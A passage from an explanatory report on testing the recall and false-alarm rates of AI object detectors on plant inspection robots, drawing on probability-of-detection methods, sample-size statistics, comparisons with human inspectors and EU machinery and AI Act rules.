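Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft parts have long had a better measure. Their field is non-destructive testing, which means checking a part for flaws without damaging it. They measure the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. One common form of the curve is

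POD(a) = 1 / [1 + (a₅₀ / a)ᵇ]

Here a is the size of the flaw, a₅₀ is the size that the inspection finds half the time, and b controls how steeply the curve rises. If a test gives an a₅₀ of 10 millimetres and a b of 3, the inspection finds 11% of 5-millimetre cracks, 50% of 10-millimetre cracks, 90% of 21-millimetre cracks and 98% of 40-millimetre cracks.

The 90% size, here 21 millimetres, is called a₉₀. A test uses a limited number of cracks, so the true a₉₀ could be larger. The standards body ASTM therefore defines an upper confidence bound, and engineers usually quote the 95% bound, written a₉₀/₉₅. If that bound is 27 millimetres, the plant should rely on the inspection only for cracks at least that long. The inspection is good enough if shorter cracks stay harmless until the next round.

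The US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) gives non-mandatory guidance on probability-of-detection (POD) studies. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, from an online handbook on cracks in aircraft structures, describes two approaches. The tester can fit a curve of detection probability against flaw size, or can test many flaws of one size and analyse the hits and misses with the binomial distribution. The curve suits cracks and leaks, which come in all sizes, while the single-size test suits a fire extinguisher.

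Some instruments return a signal strength as well as a hit or miss, which provides much more information, according to AFGROW. A detector's confidence score can stay high when the target is hidden, so counting hits and misses is safer than treating the score as a signal strength. In a POD test, engineers record signals down to the lowest usable level and set the detection threshold afterwards, weighing a₉₀ against the rate of false indications. A robot team can likewise save every low-scoring box, choose the threshold on one set of pictures, and run the real test on another. The conformal method described earlier is one way to choose the threshold.

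For a robot, the relevant size is usually the target's size in pixels. If a camera's pictures are 4,000 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, a gauge 10 centimetres across appears about 115 pixels wide from 3 metres away and 35 pixels wide from 10 metres. If the test shows that the detector needs a width of 60 pixels to find 90% of gauges, the robot has to stop within about 5.8 metres of the gauge.

Each kind of target needs its own detection curve, because size in pixels is not the only thing that affects detection. In the *SAFARI* missions, number plates were harder to detect than the smaller bottles. Even within one kind, a larger target is not always easier to detect. ASTM warns that detecting flaws of one size with a given probability does not guarantee that a larger flaw will be found. Similarly, a tank that fills the whole picture may be harder to recognise than one seen from further back.

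The test flaws also have to resemble real ones. In 2022 NASA traced its standard flaw sizes to studies from the 1970s. It found problems with how those studies had made their test flaws and analysed the results, and most of the sizes did not represent the reliability NASA had reported for them. A plant that stages oil leaks with coloured water could make a similar mistake.

### How many objects the test needs

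If a detector has a true recall of p and the trials are independent, its chance of finding n objects out of n is pⁿ. The lowest recall that a perfect result supports at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 8 this gives 0.69. The *SAFARI* robot found all eight objects at the roadside, so its result supports a recall of only about 69%. A detector that misses three objects in ten would still find all eight about once in 17 tests.

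The table shows how many objects a test needs to support a given recall at 95% confidence:

| Recall to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good detector can easily fail such a test. One with a true recall of 95%, above the 90% the test is meant to show, has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29. With a true recall of 99%, the chance is 75%. A team that needs to show 90% recall should therefore use a detector that it expects to do much better, or plan a larger test that allows some misses.

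A poor detector can also pass if the team keeps repeating the test. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten. The team should write down the number of objects and the pass mark before testing starts, and report every attempt.

The same formula works for false alarms. The detector has to process 2,995 independent clean pictures without a false alarm to show that no more than one in 1,000 sets off an alarm. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, half of the alarms were real only if the false alarm rate was about 0.09%, and showing that would take roughly 3,300 such pictures. A robot can easily collect clean pictures, but getting independent ones is harder.

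### Why frames from one video are not separate trials

Suppose a robot films eight gas cylinders, one per video, and the detector finds the cylinder in all 100 frames of each video. Treating these frames as 800 independent trials would support a recall of at least 99.6%. But successive frames of one cylinder are correlated, like the *SAFARI* robot's repeated looks at one spot. If the frames of each video always succeed or fail together, the test has only eight independent trials and supports a recall of at least 69%.

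Most real videos fall somewhere between. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth with

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per video, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same video, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With 20 videos of 50 frames each and a ρ of 0.8, the 1,000 frames are worth about 25 trials.

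What counts as a new trial depends on what the plant's operators want to know. Photographing one extinguisher on 30 different days tests the detector in changing light, but it provides little evidence about other extinguishers. If the robot will only ever visit the same 40 valves, the team can test all 40 and doesn't need to generalise to others. It still has to repeat the test under different conditions, because the weather and the state of the lens will change.

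### Running the test

The team first fixes the model version, the full query set, the threshold, the picture size and the number of frames an alarm requires, since changing any of these could affect the result. It then tests the whole chain, from the camera to the message a technician receives. A correct box that never triggers an alert counts as a miss, and so does a picture for which the model returns no usable answer.

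Someone who does not operate the detector should place the test objects and record where they are. If the team instead labels objects from the robot's own pictures, it will miss any object that the camera never showed clearly, and the measured recall will be too high. The robot should follow its normal route with its normal cameras, lens dirt and vibration.

Results have to be reported separately for each combination of distance and lighting, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. Three distances and three kinds of lighting make nine combinations, and showing 90% recall in each would take at least 261 placements with no misses. It is cheaper to start with the combination the team expects to be hardest, such as the longest distance at night. If the detector fails there, the plant can add a lamp or a closer stop before spending more on testing.

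Test rounds without the target should include things that resemble it or usually surround it, such as an empty bracket below a fire extinguisher sign. The team should also list false alarms by inspection stop to reveal any fixture that the detector always mislabels.

The detector should be tested again after any change to the model, wording, threshold or camera, since even replacing a word in the query with a synonym can sharply lower performance. Rerunning the detector on stored pictures can reveal a serious drop within hours, but the decision to pass it should be based on new pictures, because a team that keeps tuning on the same pictures will eventually fit the detector to them. Models that run on a supplier's servers need particular attention, since the supplier may be able to update them without the plant changing anything. A query that an operator types during a round is untested, so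 an empty result is not enough to declare the area clear.

### How reliable are human inspectors?

A detector that misses one leak in ten may still be better than the inspection it replaces. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (Moore, 2001) reports a study for the US Federal Highway Administration in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the condition of each bridge's main parts from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and the same part could receive up to five different ratings.

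A journal paper on the same study, *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, estimates that 95% of ratings fall within two points of the average, and only 68% within one point. For a part with an average rating of 5, two points either way runs from 3 ("serious") to 7 ("good").

Even during in-depth inspections, people usually noted widespread defects but were unlikely to find local ones such as cracks. Few teams accurately mapped where the layers of a bridge deck had separated.

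That study is 25 years old. More recent evidence comes mainly from people who label everyday pictures. The MS-COCO labellers overlooked some objects, but people were clearly better than SAM 3 at judging whether a named thing was in a picture. Neither result comes from trained inspectors working on site.

A plant can best judge the robot against its own technicians, using its own targets. It can send both past the same placed objects, without telling the technicians which rounds are tests. For hazards too rare or dangerous to stage, it can run the robot alongside normal inspections for several months and compare what each finds. Suppose the technicians find 20 leaks and the robot finds 18, including 15 that the technicians also found. The robot's estimated recall is then 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the technicians' is 15 out of 18, or 83%. Both estimates will be too high if some leaks are hard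 for everyone to see, such as those behind a tank.

The test should include repeated rounds past the same objects, because more frequent inspection helps only if the robot's misses vary between rounds. A robot that finds half of the leaks on each daily round would find 99% of them within a week if its misses were independent, but more rounds would not help if it missed the same half every day. The report should state how many objects the robot never found. It should also record what the technicians noticed that was not on the robot's query list, because those findings would be lost if the robot replaced the technicians.

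### When the detector performs a safety function

In the European Union, the legal requirements depend largely on whether the detector performs a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A detector that stops a walking robot when a person steps into its path would almost certainly qualify. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive.

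According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk machinery, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The regulation does not define that phrase. A detector whose parameters stay fixed after training does not evolve in the ordinary sense, but the certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the phrase covers such models too. Intertek sells such assessments, so it would benefit from a broad reading. An official guide may settle the question. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that the European Commission planned to publish the guide in the last quarter of 2026, and draft chapters appeared in October.

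Even on the narrow reading, devices that detect people are on a second list. Their manufacturers can assess them without an outside body only if they fully apply official European standards covering all the relevant requirements.

Some of the regulation's technical requirements match the test design above. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions themselves. The manufacturer must set the limits of those functions in its risk assessment, and operators may not change settings where this could create a hazard. The last rule fits poorly with a detector that accepts any words as a query. If a robot stops for "person" and an operator changes the query to "worker", the regulation could well forbid the change. A manufacturer would probably have to lock the query for the stop function and allow free-text queries only for the inspection camera.

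The EU's AI Act would have added further requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when they apply and what they cover. The Act's rules for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

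Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, points out that the essential safety requirements for machinery remain fully in force. These requirements cover part of the forklift case. From January 2027, machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. However, only national authorities can request the data, so the driver might never see it, and the duty depends on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which is undefined.

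Manufacturers also have few technical standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one official standard under the Act had appeared, and it concerns quality management at AI providers. A report on machine learning in machinery from the international standards body ISO (2022) excludes AI in safety sensors. A later report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers AI inside safety functions. IBF Solutions describes it as covering the risk factors and available methods, which makes it a useful starting point for manufacturers.

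### When the detector only advises

A detector labelled "advisory" can still count as a safety component under the amended AI Act. A system is a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, but not if it is used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months before the amendment, count detecting worn safety-related parts as a safety function and list missed detections (false negatives) among the malfunctions to consider. A company that advertises its robot as a way to catch dangerous wear would struggle to argue that the detector has no safety purpose.

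The high-risk rules for products apply only if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product requires an outside assessment. A robot's leak detector is not normally part of the pump it photographs, so many advisory inspections probably fall outside these rules. They may still come under the Act's list of sensitive uses, which, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. A gas network operator that relies on a robot's findings to decide whether a pipeline stays in service should check before December 2027 whether the list covers that use.

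The Machinery Regulation sets no minimum recall or maximum false alarm rate for AI detectors. It requires the manufacturer to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and reduce the risk accordingly, so the manufacturer has to work out and justify its own figures. For a purely advisory detector, the plant has to do this, and the right figures depend on which checks its staff stop doing. A recall of 70% adds some protection if technicians still walk the whole route, but if the robot's rounds replace theirs, three in ten hazards go undetected.
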